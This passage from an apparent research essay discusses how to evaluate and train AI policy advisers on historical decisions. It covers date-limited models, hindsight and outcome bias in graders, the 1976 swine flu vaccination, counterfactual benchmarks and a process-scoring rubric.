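Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than either. Some of the gap between Qwen3-4B and talkie comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the everyday questions in older prose, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% and talkie 52.3%.

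Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that scanning errors explain part of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on conventionally scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. Better scans and more text should therefore narrow the gap.

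A modern model can know more about a period than a model trained only on that period's text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. When the models wrote their own answers, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 out of 100 on knowledge and reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 96.1. A second test measured how much probability each model gave to the authentic answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base version beat all the other models on this test, including its modern twin, but the test included only models with openly available weights, so it does not show that talkie would beat GPT-6-Astra.

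Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more on their own answers, rather than from models without information about later events. That may be right for a chatbot that has to sound like someone from 1913, but it doesn't help with outcome-based training, because a modern model that writes perfect 1913 prose still contains information about the war that broke out in 1914.

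The finance models have more recent cutoffs but are also weak. ChronoGPT-Instruct won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with a small modern chat model, and its 2010 version filled in "Bill Gates" for the 2020 election when prompted to complete the list of presidents. The DatedGPT models that Yan and colleagues list scored 23% to 24% on a broad academic exam where guessing gives 25%.

### What a date-limited model can do

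The *Chronologic* results suggest that a date-limited model is more useful for reading case files than for writing them. A developer can give the model a finished case file and check the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes. If a model with training data ending in 1913 assigns a 95% probability to a war that surprised most governments, the case file probably reveals the outcome.

A date-limited model can also serve as a control for measuring leakage, by setting a limit on how much a modern adviser gains from foreknowledge. Suppose the adviser averages a Brier score of 0.10 on a set of old episodes, and the weaker, date-limited model averages 0.24. If the adviser without foreknowledge would forecast at least as well as the date-limited model, its score would be no worse than 0.24, so foreknowledge improved its score by at most 0.14.

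He and colleagues apply this reasoning to stock trading. Relative to risk, trading on ChronoGPT-Instruct's reading of the news earned 54% as much as trading on a larger modern model's reading, so at least that share of the larger model's performance did not depend on hindsight. The rest could come from hindsight or from the larger model's greater ability. Comparing earlier and later models from one family separates the two better, because their ability is similar. Yan and colleagues made this comparison and found that the later models' additional information helped predict returns from years those models had already read about.

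A date-limited model has more serious problems as an adviser than low test scores. It shares the errors of its period. In their 2025 paper, Underwood and colleagues mention beri-beri, which writers before the First World War often explained as a fungal disease. It is a vitamin deficiency, so an adviser trained on those writers could give a government bad advice about feeding prisoners or soldiers. The model was also never trained on the secret files. Officials knew their own war plans and had read years of intelligence reports, so the case file has to explain much that they took for granted. TypewriterLM's text is also mostly American and British and mostly from the nineteenth century, so the model is poorly prepared to advise Vienna in July 1914. A date-limited model also can't be used to advise on a decision today.

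Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on the doctrines of the time might have started a nuclear war in three Cold War crises. In October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured conventional air strikes on Cuba, and no sensor could show that the Soviet warheads were absent, so destroying the missiles early would have looked cautious. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. That November, Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and the American general Leonard Perroots advised against responding in kind.

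The Brookings essay is right that a model trained to imitate official doctrine can learn its mistakes, which is a reason to grade advice on more than agreement with officials. But the essay is a thought experiment, and nobody has tested its claim on a model trained only on texts from the period. The doctrine of the time also contained arguments for restraint. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, since a small one would provoke retaliation without disarming the Soviet Union. This is ordinary deterrence theory, which a model trained on the strategic writing of 1983 could have learned. The essay concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint.

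People also showed restraint in all three examples, so the examples can't show how often people and AI systems would each get such decisions wrong. Testing a modern model on Petrov's decision would not be fair, because its training data probably includes accounts of what he did. A fair test needs a capable model whose training data ends shortly before September 1983, and none of the models in the table has a cutoff between 1946 and 1999.

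### Decisions made after the cutoff

With a recent decision, the developer can use a modern model with its full capabilities. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) did this with the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Li and colleagues questioned five models whose training had ended before the war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and for each one gave the models news articles that 12 outlets had published before then. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, although a length limit later cut off the oldest. The models answered 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and five open questions about where the war was heading.

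On 27 February, the models put the chance of direct American strikes on Iran at 75% to 90%. Across the study, they did better on questions about energy and trade than on questions about leaders' intentions or which countries would join the war. On whether Britain would take part, for example, Gemini gave a lot of weight to opposition politicians who wanted to join, while Claude and GPT-5.4 noted that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes.

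The overall score, 0.72, is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the average distance between forecast and outcome, so answering 50% every time would score 0.50. Unlike with the Brier score, forecasters can expect a higher score if they exaggerate. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate the results, and they treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning. They also asked each model each question only once.

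The case files also seem to have contained later news, perhaps because outlets had updated their articles without changing the timestamps. One question, set just after the first American and Israeli strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the chance at 95%, and its reasons included Iranian missile strikes that had already hit American bases. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, an appointment that Li and colleagues date to 3 March. A developer can keep later news out by saving articles as they appear and writing the questions before anyone knows the answers.

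Even a clean study of this kind provides little evidence about whether a decision was good. Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event to happen, and they note that events that have not happened yet may still happen. Nobody could know in March 2026 whether the strikes had made any of the countries involved safer. Historians will not have the secret files for decades, so there is no settled verdict to compare the advice with. The adviser doesn't have the files either, so the study tests how well it advises using public information, without the secret information a president would have.

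Recent crises are also scarce. The International Crisis Behavior Project's dataset averages about five a year. If that rate holds, about five crises are new to a model whose training ended a year ago, and some of those are too recent to grade. The 42 questions about Iran don't solve this, because they all concern one war. Forecasting questions about the news are far more plentiful, but few involve a government's choice between courses of action.

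Moving to a newer model also reduces the number of usable episodes. The training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2026 will include how the fighting in Iran went, so the developer will have to start again with later events. Keeping an older model helps for a while. Llama-3.3-70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, would have about 15 usable crises by the end of 2026, but it is much weaker than the newest models. The developer gives up some ability to get more years of events that are not in the model's training data, which is a milder form of the tradeoff involved in using date-limited models.

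### Which one to use

To find out whether an adviser is ready for use, evaluators should test it on decisions made after its training cutoff, because results from a date-limited model can't show how well a different, stronger model will advise. They should leave a margin of some months, since a stated cutoff may not be exact.

To find out what people could have foreseen, or whether a case file reveals the outcome, trainers can use a date-limited model whose training data ends shortly before the decision. Where no such model exists, as for most of the Cold War, they can use forecasts that officials or journalists wrote down at the time.

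Neither approach supplies enough good training material, so most training episodes will have to be older ones that a modern model shows no sign of remembering. The developer should save the recent episodes for the final test.

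## What a good or bad outcome says about the decision

Even when a model does not remember how a historical episode ended, a developer who grades its advice by the outcome can misjudge it, because a decision's outcome does not always match its quality. People who know the outcome also find it hard to judge the decision separately. When the model recommends something the government did not do, there is no known outcome to grade it by.

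### How knowing the result changes the judge

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of the 1814 fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told one group nothing about how it ended. He told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% and 38%.

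Students also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

This is hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiments and two failed ones. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. But other researchers have found the bias in many different settings over fifty years, and warning people about it has little effect. A developer who wants an unbiased human grader should therefore withhold the outcome, since asking the grader to ignore it is unlikely to work.

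A grader can also show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied it in five experiments with undergraduates, using medical decisions and gambles for money. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient recovers in some versions and dies in others. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the odds, yet they rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good. In the gambles, they also rated it as better when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

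The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, and their ratings of decisions with good and bad outcomes differed by 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations. A later replication with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, found a larger difference of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The difference appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Considering the result is sometimes reasonable, because graders of historical decisions rarely have everything the officials knew. A success may be a sign that the officials had good information that was never archived. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving their students all the information, which a historical grader can't do. Even so, a fuller case file is a better remedy than relying on the result.

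#### When the judge is a model

Many developers will use a language model as the grader, and there is less evidence about how models handle a known result. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases, including hindsight bias, on 20 models in management scenarios and found each bias in at least some of the models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes fallacy oversight, a bias closer to outcome bias, in which a model judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final answer is right. The paper's example is an argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. A model with this bias would give full marks to an adviser that reached the successful policy through bad reasoning.

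The outcomes of other cases may also affect the grader's judgment. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes pushed a model's decision on a new case in opposite directions. It is therefore safer to have the grader judge one episode at a time.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a design that developers could copy. A model estimates the probability of an outcome from a short description of a situation. In separate conversations, it is told that the outcome happened and asked what it would have predicted from the description alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Comparing the answers measures both hindsight bias and the effect of the instruction. Of 45 planned tests covering several biases, only one found an effect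 above the size that Jhang had set in advance as important. That effect was in how one model confirmed an outcome it had just been told, not in how it reconstructed a forecast. This is mildly reassuring, but the study mainly tested answer formats and used everyday situations.

None of these studies measures how much a known outcome changes a model's grade for policy advice. A developer can measure this by giving the grader the same advice three times, with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome. If the grades are 8, 5 and 7 out of 10, the outcome alone can change a grade by up to three points.

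### The arithmetic of luck

Even a perfectly fair grader can learn little from a single result. Suppose a government can choose between two policies, and the better one succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 60%. If someone could try both, and their results were independent, the four combinations would have these probabilities:

| | Worse policy succeeds | Worse policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Better policy succeeds** | 42% | 28% |
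| **Better policy fails** | 18% | 12% |

The results differ in 28% + 18% = 46% of episodes. A grader who always preferred the policy that worked would be wrong in 18/46, or 39%, of those, because the worse policy succeeds and the better one fails.

Suppose the better policy succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 60%, and the grader initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to have recommended either. After a success, the probability that the adviser recommended the better policy rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54%. After a failure, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%.

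More episodes help, but slowly. By the usual standards, a study should have no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of episodes needed for each policy is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

That makes 700 episodes, more than the 512 international crises since 1918 in the dataset described earlier, and few of those crises involved the same two choices. The number of episodes needed falls quickly as the difference in success rates grows. For policies that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the same formula gives 17 episodes each. A fairly small number of outcomes can therefore be enough to identify terrible advice, but most disputes among competent advisers are about smaller differences.

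Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem, because if a developer trains a model on an unlucky episode ten times, the model receives the same misleading grade each time.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

A 1976 US decision about swine flu shows how poorly a decision's result can reflect its quality. The account below follows *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which Richard Neustadt, the co-author of *Thinking in Time*, and the physician Harvey Fineberg wrote from files and interviews at the request of the US health secretary.

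In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. Laboratories found a swine flu virus in some of them, including one who had died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had been infected. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had any protection. But by March, nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere else.

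The government's expert committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but nobody argued over numbers at the meeting. (They told Neustadt and Fineberg these odds after the event, when hindsight could have lowered them.) After the meeting, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memorandum in which he called a pandemic "a strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating all 213 million Americans within three months, at an estimated cost of $134 million. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown". Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

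President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in eleven weeks. The pandemic never came, and apart from the soldiers, doctors found one human case they couldn't trace directly to pigs. But some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and a writer in The New York Times called it a fiasco.

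#### Working out the threshold

Whether vaccination was sensible in March depends on the probability of a pandemic and on the costs. Let C be the cost of the programme, L the loss from a pandemic if nobody prepares, and s the share of that loss that vaccination would prevent. The programme is worth its cost on average if the probability p is high enough that p × s × L exceeds C, or

p > C / (s × L)

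Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half of that. With Sencer's figure of $134 million for the programme, vaccination was worth its cost if the chance of an epidemic was above 134/3,000, or about 4.5%, which is within the range of the experts' private odds. An adviser should have opposed the programme if they put the chance at 2% and supported it if they put it at 10%.

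The next table varies the assumptions. The $6 billion and $134 million come from the time, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Programme cost | Pandemic loss | Share prevented | Threshold | At 2% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $134 million | $6 billion | 50% | 4.5% | Don't vaccinate | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
| $134 million | $6 billion | 25% | 8.9% | Don't vaccinate | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
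| $500 million | $6 billion | 50% | 16.7% | Don't vaccinate | Don't vaccinate | Vaccinate |
| $134 million | $1 billion | 50% | 26.8% | Don't vaccinate | Don't vaccinate | Don't vaccinate |

The third row could represent an adviser who counts side effects and damage to public trust as harms, and the last row could represent one who expects a mild pandemic. Few of the scientists at the March meeting expected a very severe pandemic.

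Schoenbaum and colleagues published a fuller calculation six months after the decision. Using expert estimates collected anonymously, they assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and concluded that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. They calculated that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. A Gallup poll reported at the end of August found that 53% of Americans intended to get it.

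The officials had reasoned differently. Reuel Stallones, a member of the expert committee, later explained the committee's logic with a two-by-two grid of programme or no programme against pandemic or no pandemic. Only a pandemic without a programme caused avoidable harm. This treats the programme as having no downside, so any possibility of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone. Mathews likewise said that a probability above zero was enough for action if there was time. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, 2009) describes the choice more fully, as a small but nearly certain harm from acting early against an uncertain chance of a much greater harm.

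#### What the missing pandemic does to training

No pandemic came, but that does not change the figures in the table. When the risk of a pandemic is 10%, none comes nine times out of ten. Under the assumptions in the first row, vaccinating against that risk loses $134 million in each of those nine cases and gains $2,866 million in the tenth, for an average gain of $166 million.

This is a serious problem for outcome labels, because an adviser who recommends the right precaution will usually look wasteful. If a training set contains 20 alarms of this kind, the chance that none of them turns into a disaster is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A model trained on a set without disasters would learn never to recommend precautions. If the label records only whether the precaution proved necessary, and ignores the size of the losses, the model will learn the same lesson even from a typical set.

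Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that all-out action was a mistake "in the absence of manifest danger", and they mainly blamed overconfident experts and a failure to plan for reconsidering the decision. They did not base this criticism on the fact that no pandemic came. They also credited the programme with vaccinating twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign. But they knew the outcome when they wrote, and they acknowledge using hindsight to select from their material. Nobody can say how harshly they would have judged the same meetings if the virus had returned that winter.

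### The option nobody tried

At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country sooner. In *Reflections*, the report's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before giving it to everyone. They believe this would have served the country well even if the virus had come back.

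If an adviser recommended Alexander's course, the record couldn't show how it would have turned out, because it wasn't taken. According to *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010), the World Health Organization did recommend waiting, but it did so because its member states had limited capacity. Some countries waited, but no pandemic followed, so their experience can't show how well waiting would have worked in one.

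Rewarding an adviser for disagreeing whenever the real decision turned out badly can reward bad advice, because good decisions sometimes fail through bad luck. In the earlier example, one policy succeeds 70% of the time and the other 60%. If governments choose the better policy in 80% of episodes, it fails in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all episodes, and the worse one fails in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Three quarters of the failures therefore follow the right choice, and in those episodes the adviser would be rewarded for recommending the worse policy.

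An untaken option is easier to judge when the decision couldn't have affected the uncertain event. The 1976 swine flu virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine, so the vaccination campaign can't explain its disappearance. A grader can therefore be fairly sure that stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it would have led to neither a pandemic nor vaccine-related paralysis. The same reasoning works for storms or harvests, but not when the uncertain event is another government's response. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites in Cuba, Khrushchev would have faced a different situation, so what he did after the blockade is weak evidence of how he would have reacted.

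#### Arguing about what would have happened

Historians and political scientists fill the gap with counterfactual arguments. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin propose six criteria for judging them:

1. The argument states clearly what changes and what follows from it.
2. The steps that connect the two are consistent with each other and with the change.
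3. The change rewrites as little of the known history as possible.
4. The steps agree with well-established theory.
5. They agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. They have further implications that someone can check against real evidence.

The stockpile does well on the third criterion, because a real adviser raised it at a real meeting. The sixth is harder to meet. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with the vaccine in hand, they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of the virus's return. At its peak in November, the actual campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people a week. At that rate, it would have reached about 55 million people in two months, or a quarter of the population. This makes the sceptics' claim less convincing but doesn't refute it, because a visible epidemic would have made people and officials hurry.

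These criteria can rule out weak arguments, but several arguments that contradict each other may still meet them. A developer can use the criteria to decide which options not taken deserve credit, but should not record that judgment as an outcome label.

Models can write counterfactuals much faster than historians, but not yet reliably. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 what-if questions. Half of the score was the share of causal links that the answer supported, and the other half was how well it met requirements specific to the question. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. It supported 73% of its causal links on science and technology but 57% on history and society, where the other five models were also weaker.

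The most common fault in every model's low-scoring answers was a causal gap, where the answer jumped to a consequence without explaining how it would come about. Of the low-scoring answers, 49% to 70% had this fault, and 15% to 39% drifted from the premise, which in a historical episode could mean reverting to what really happened.

A better score would not solve the main problem. Wang and colleagues note that their method measures whether an answer is coherent and well supported, not whether its causal claims are true. A model could score 100 with a persuasive account of an air strike on Cuba and still be wrong about how Khrushchev would have reacted.

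### Worlds that can be replayed

In a simulated world, by contrast, a researcher can go back to the moment of decision, change the choice and see what happens. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up its FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) to study how well people judge what would have happened under a different choice, using simulations in which the answer can be known.

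*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for language models, built from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. It has 475 worlds and 1,900 decision points. The researchers continue the game from a saved point without changes, then run it again from the same point after an edit, such as removing money from a treasury or changing one civilisation's attitude to another. They also make placebo edits that should have almost no effect.

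Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of a change better than chance, but they predicted its size poorly. The researchers score size as 1 minus the total error divided by the total real effect, so a model that predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and the model predicts a rise of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. All eleven models scored below zero in the main test, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. They generally overreacted, and changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit. An adviser with this fault would exaggerate what a government could achieve by acting.

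Luck affects outcomes even in the game. Li and colleagues estimate that a forecaster who knew everything about the game except its future random draws would score only 0.39. But unlike a historian, a researcher can run the same plan many times and grade it by its average result.

In a direct test of advice, four models advised a fixed player in 36 worlds, and each plan ran four times for 20 turns. Advice from Opus and from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the player's score by 1.28 and 1.40 points compared with a plan that the player had reviewed alone. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at forecasting how the game would develop without interference. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good forecaster will give good advice. In one game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, a case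 much like the 1976 vaccine. Because the game is a simulation, a researcher can replay it to find out how often the attack comes.

The drawback is that the adviser learns the rules of the game, which may differ from how the real world works. In the standard version of Freeciv, computer players rarely ended wars, so the researchers changed the program to allow ceasefires. An adviser trained on the original version might have concluded that peace is almost impossible to restore. Scores on the benchmark do correlate with scores on real forecasting tests, but each comparison covers only four to six models, and Li and colleagues say that the results do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Simulated worlds can help teach an adviser to compare options and account for chance, but they can't show how an air strike in 1962 would have turned out.

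### Grading forecasts within the episode

Outcomes are much more useful for grading dated forecasts of specific events than for grading decisions. The record shows whether the event happened by the date, and forecasters get the best expected Brier score (lower is better) by giving the probability they actually believe. But the forecast that seems most important may not be the most useful one. On the question of whether a swine flu pandemic would come by the spring of 1977, an adviser who said 2% scores 0.0004 and one who said 20% scores 0.04. Both scores are excellent, although the two advisers should have disagreed about the vaccination programme. Only someone who thought a pandemic very likely, as the virologist Edwin Kilbourne did, would score badly. A forecast of 80%, for example, would score 0.64.

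Smaller events within the episode are better evidence about the decision than the overall outcome is. Neustadt and Fineberg list assumptions that Sencer's plan depended on but nobody examined in advance. A developer could turn several of them into questions that apply to any vaccination programme.

| Question | Assumption in March 1976 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will vaccination start on schedule? | It could begin in the summer | It began on 1 October |
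| Will the programme need a new law on liability? | No | Congress passed one in August |
| Will one dose per person be enough? | Yes | Children needed two |
| Will it reach its target within three months? | 213 million people | Just over 40 million in eleven weeks |

An adviser who gave each of the four assumptions a 90% chance of holding would score 0.81 on each, while one who gave each a 30% chance would score 0.09. The assumptions also affect the recommendation, because delays and low acceptance reduce the share of the loss that vaccination can prevent, which raises the threshold. A developer should give the episode the weight of one case rather than four, because one delay can cause another and the four tests are therefore not independent.

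The same approach is of some use when the adviser disagrees with the government. The developer first records the recommendation, then reveals what the government decided and asks what will follow. In the Cuban case, the adviser might recommend an air strike, learn that Kennedy has chosen a blockade, and then give the probability that Soviet ships will turn back within a week. The developer can score that forecast against what happened, but should leave out any forecast of what would have followed the air strike, because there is no outcome to check it against.

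Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to state probabilities because two people who give different numbers have to explain why, which reveals their assumptions. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give any. A developer can require a model to state probabilities every time and check whether its recommendation follows from them. If the model puts the chance of a pandemic at 2%, accepts 4.5% as the threshold for vaccinating everyone, and still recommends doing so, a grader can identify the mistake without knowing what happened in the winter of 1976.

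## Scoring how the decision was made

A process score grades how an adviser reached its recommendation, including whether it ignored its own threshold. It can also be given to recommendations that no government tried. But it is useful only if careful decisions turn out better on average than careless ones. Political psychologists have tested whether they do, using real crises.

### Whether careful decisions turn out better

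In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis compared American policy disasters, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with decisions he thought officials had handled well. He blamed the disasters on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Janis and Leon Mann later listed seven symptoms of defective decision-making, which Aldag and Fuller (1993) reproduce in *Beyond Fiasco*:

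1. The group surveys too few alternatives.
2. It does not think through all its objectives.
3. It does not re-examine the course it prefers.
4. It does not go back to courses it rejected earlier.
5. It searches poorly for information.
6. It is biased in how it uses the information it has.
7. It makes no contingency plans.

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) looked for these symptoms in presidential decisions during 19 crises. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected US vital interests and international conflict. Decisions with many symptoms tended to have worse results for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's (1998) review of groupthink research, reports that the crises dated from 1947 to 1973 and that the process and outcome scores were independent.

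The study's abstract gives the direction of the association but not its size. A study of 19 cases has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or more, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Small studies that find an association therefore tend to overstate its size.

In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow repeated the test on 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. They used case studies to code three types of factor: the situation (such as stress and time pressure), the structure of the group, and how the group processed information. Group structure and information processing were significantly related to outcomes for the national interest and to the level of conflict. The situation made very little difference to the outcomes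 or to how well the group processed information.

Difficult crises might cause both careless decisions and bad outcomes, which would make carelessness look harmful even if it had no effect. Stress and time pressure made little difference, which makes this explanation less likely, though a crisis can also be difficult in other ways, such as having a determined opponent. In a later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Schafer and Crichlow extended the work to 39 cases under nine administrations and again concluded that the process affects the outcome.

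Some of these findings about groups don't apply to a single AI adviser because it has no colleagues to agree with, but it can still defer to a leader. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) traced the errors in the 19 crises that Herek and colleagues studied to five conditions, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. In one experiment that Esser reviews, groups whose leaders stated a preferred solution early tended to adopt it. A developer can test an adviser for the same weakness by including the leader's preference in the case file, as in the Cuban example, and grading whether the adviser examines it.

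### What survives Welch's criticism

Herek and colleagues' best-documented case was the Cuban missile crisis. Welch (1989) argued in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* that their sources looked incomplete given new evidence. He also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

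Changing the score of one crisis out of 19 would not necessarily remove the association. The greater worry is that the other 18 crises had thinner records, so their scores may be even less reliable. But Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 study starts in 1975, two years after the last of Herek and colleagues' crises, so the two studies share no cases. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on the score for the missile crisis. The score for any single decision is much less certain than the general finding, because a newly released tape can show that officials discussed an option they had seemed to ignore.

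This problem is smaller for an AI adviser because the grader has its complete answer, so no missing part of the advice will turn up later.

Welch's objection to the criteria is harder to dismiss. Janis admired how Kennedy's group handled the missile crisis, but Esser describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley that divides the crisis into two decisions. The group first decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. It then carefully considered what form the response should take and chose the blockade. A single score for the whole crisis would hide this difference, so a developer should score each decision separately.

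*The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that faulty premises guided the group throughout. If that is right, officials can compare their options carefully and still start from a wrong belief about their opponent. So a process score should also cover whether the adviser examined its assumptions.

### Coders who know the ending

Researchers who score historical decisions usually know the outcomes, which can make their reasoning circular. A coder who knows that a policy failed looks for faults in how it was decided, finds them, and reports that faults go with failure. Aldag and Fuller point out that many studies of groupthink began with a failed decision and then searched it for symptoms. They also cite experimental evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process, so knowing the outcome can bias process scores.

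Scoring the process and the outcome independently, as Herek and colleagues did, only partly prevents knowledge of the outcome from biasing the process scores. Even if the coders don't see the experts' ratings, they know how the Vietnam War ended. The people who wrote the case studies also knew, and so had reason to describe the ignored warnings at length.

However, coders don't always find a faulty process behind a bad outcome. Esser describes a study of ten cases by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who compared historians' accounts of each decision with profiles of good and bad group processes. The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran failed, but the decision to attempt it did not match the groupthink profile. Another researcher had found all eight of Janis's signs of groupthink in the same decision. Esser finds Tetlock's more systematic analysis more persuasive, but the disagreement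 shows how much a score can depend on the coder.

Laboratory experiments can avoid the circularity by assigning groups to different procedures and, in some cases, giving them problems with an objectively correct answer. Of the four such experiments in Esser's review, three gave some support to the idea that poor procedures do harm, and one found no effect on decision quality. The participants were mostly students working on invented problems, so the experiments support the crisis studies only modestly.

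Developers who want to score what officials did can borrow rules from a study of a disputed building project at Kent State University, which Esser also describes. Its two researchers required at least two examples of each fault, never counted the same example towards two faults, and excluded evidence if another source questioned its validity. These rules limit how much one vivid anecdote can affect a coder's scores.

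### A rubric for AI advice

The rubric below turns the seven symptoms into five items and adds a sixth on probabilities. For each item, the adviser gets two points for using it to reach the recommendation, one for only mentioning it, and none for leaving it out.

| Item | What earns two points |
|---|---|
| Objectives and assumptions | Says what the government is trying to achieve, which goals conflict, and which belief the advice depends on most |
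| Options | Compares at least three different courses, including waiting, and gives the best case for one it rejects |
| Contrary evidence | Gives the strongest evidence in the case file against its own recommendation, and answers it |
| Missing information | Says what nobody knows yet, what could be found out before the deadline, and whether it is worth the delay |
| Probabilities | Gives a probability and a reason for each event that matters, and a recommendation that follows from them |
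| What would change the advice | Names an observable event that would change the recommendation, and says what to do then |

The items describe what a good adviser does rather than errors to avoid. Aldag and Fuller criticise the groupthink literature for studying only errors, because a decision can be free of obvious mistakes and still be poor.

The rubric also needs to fail some answers outright, however good the rest of their reasoning is. An answer fails if it invents a fact, relies on something nobody knew by the decision date, or gives an impossible probability.

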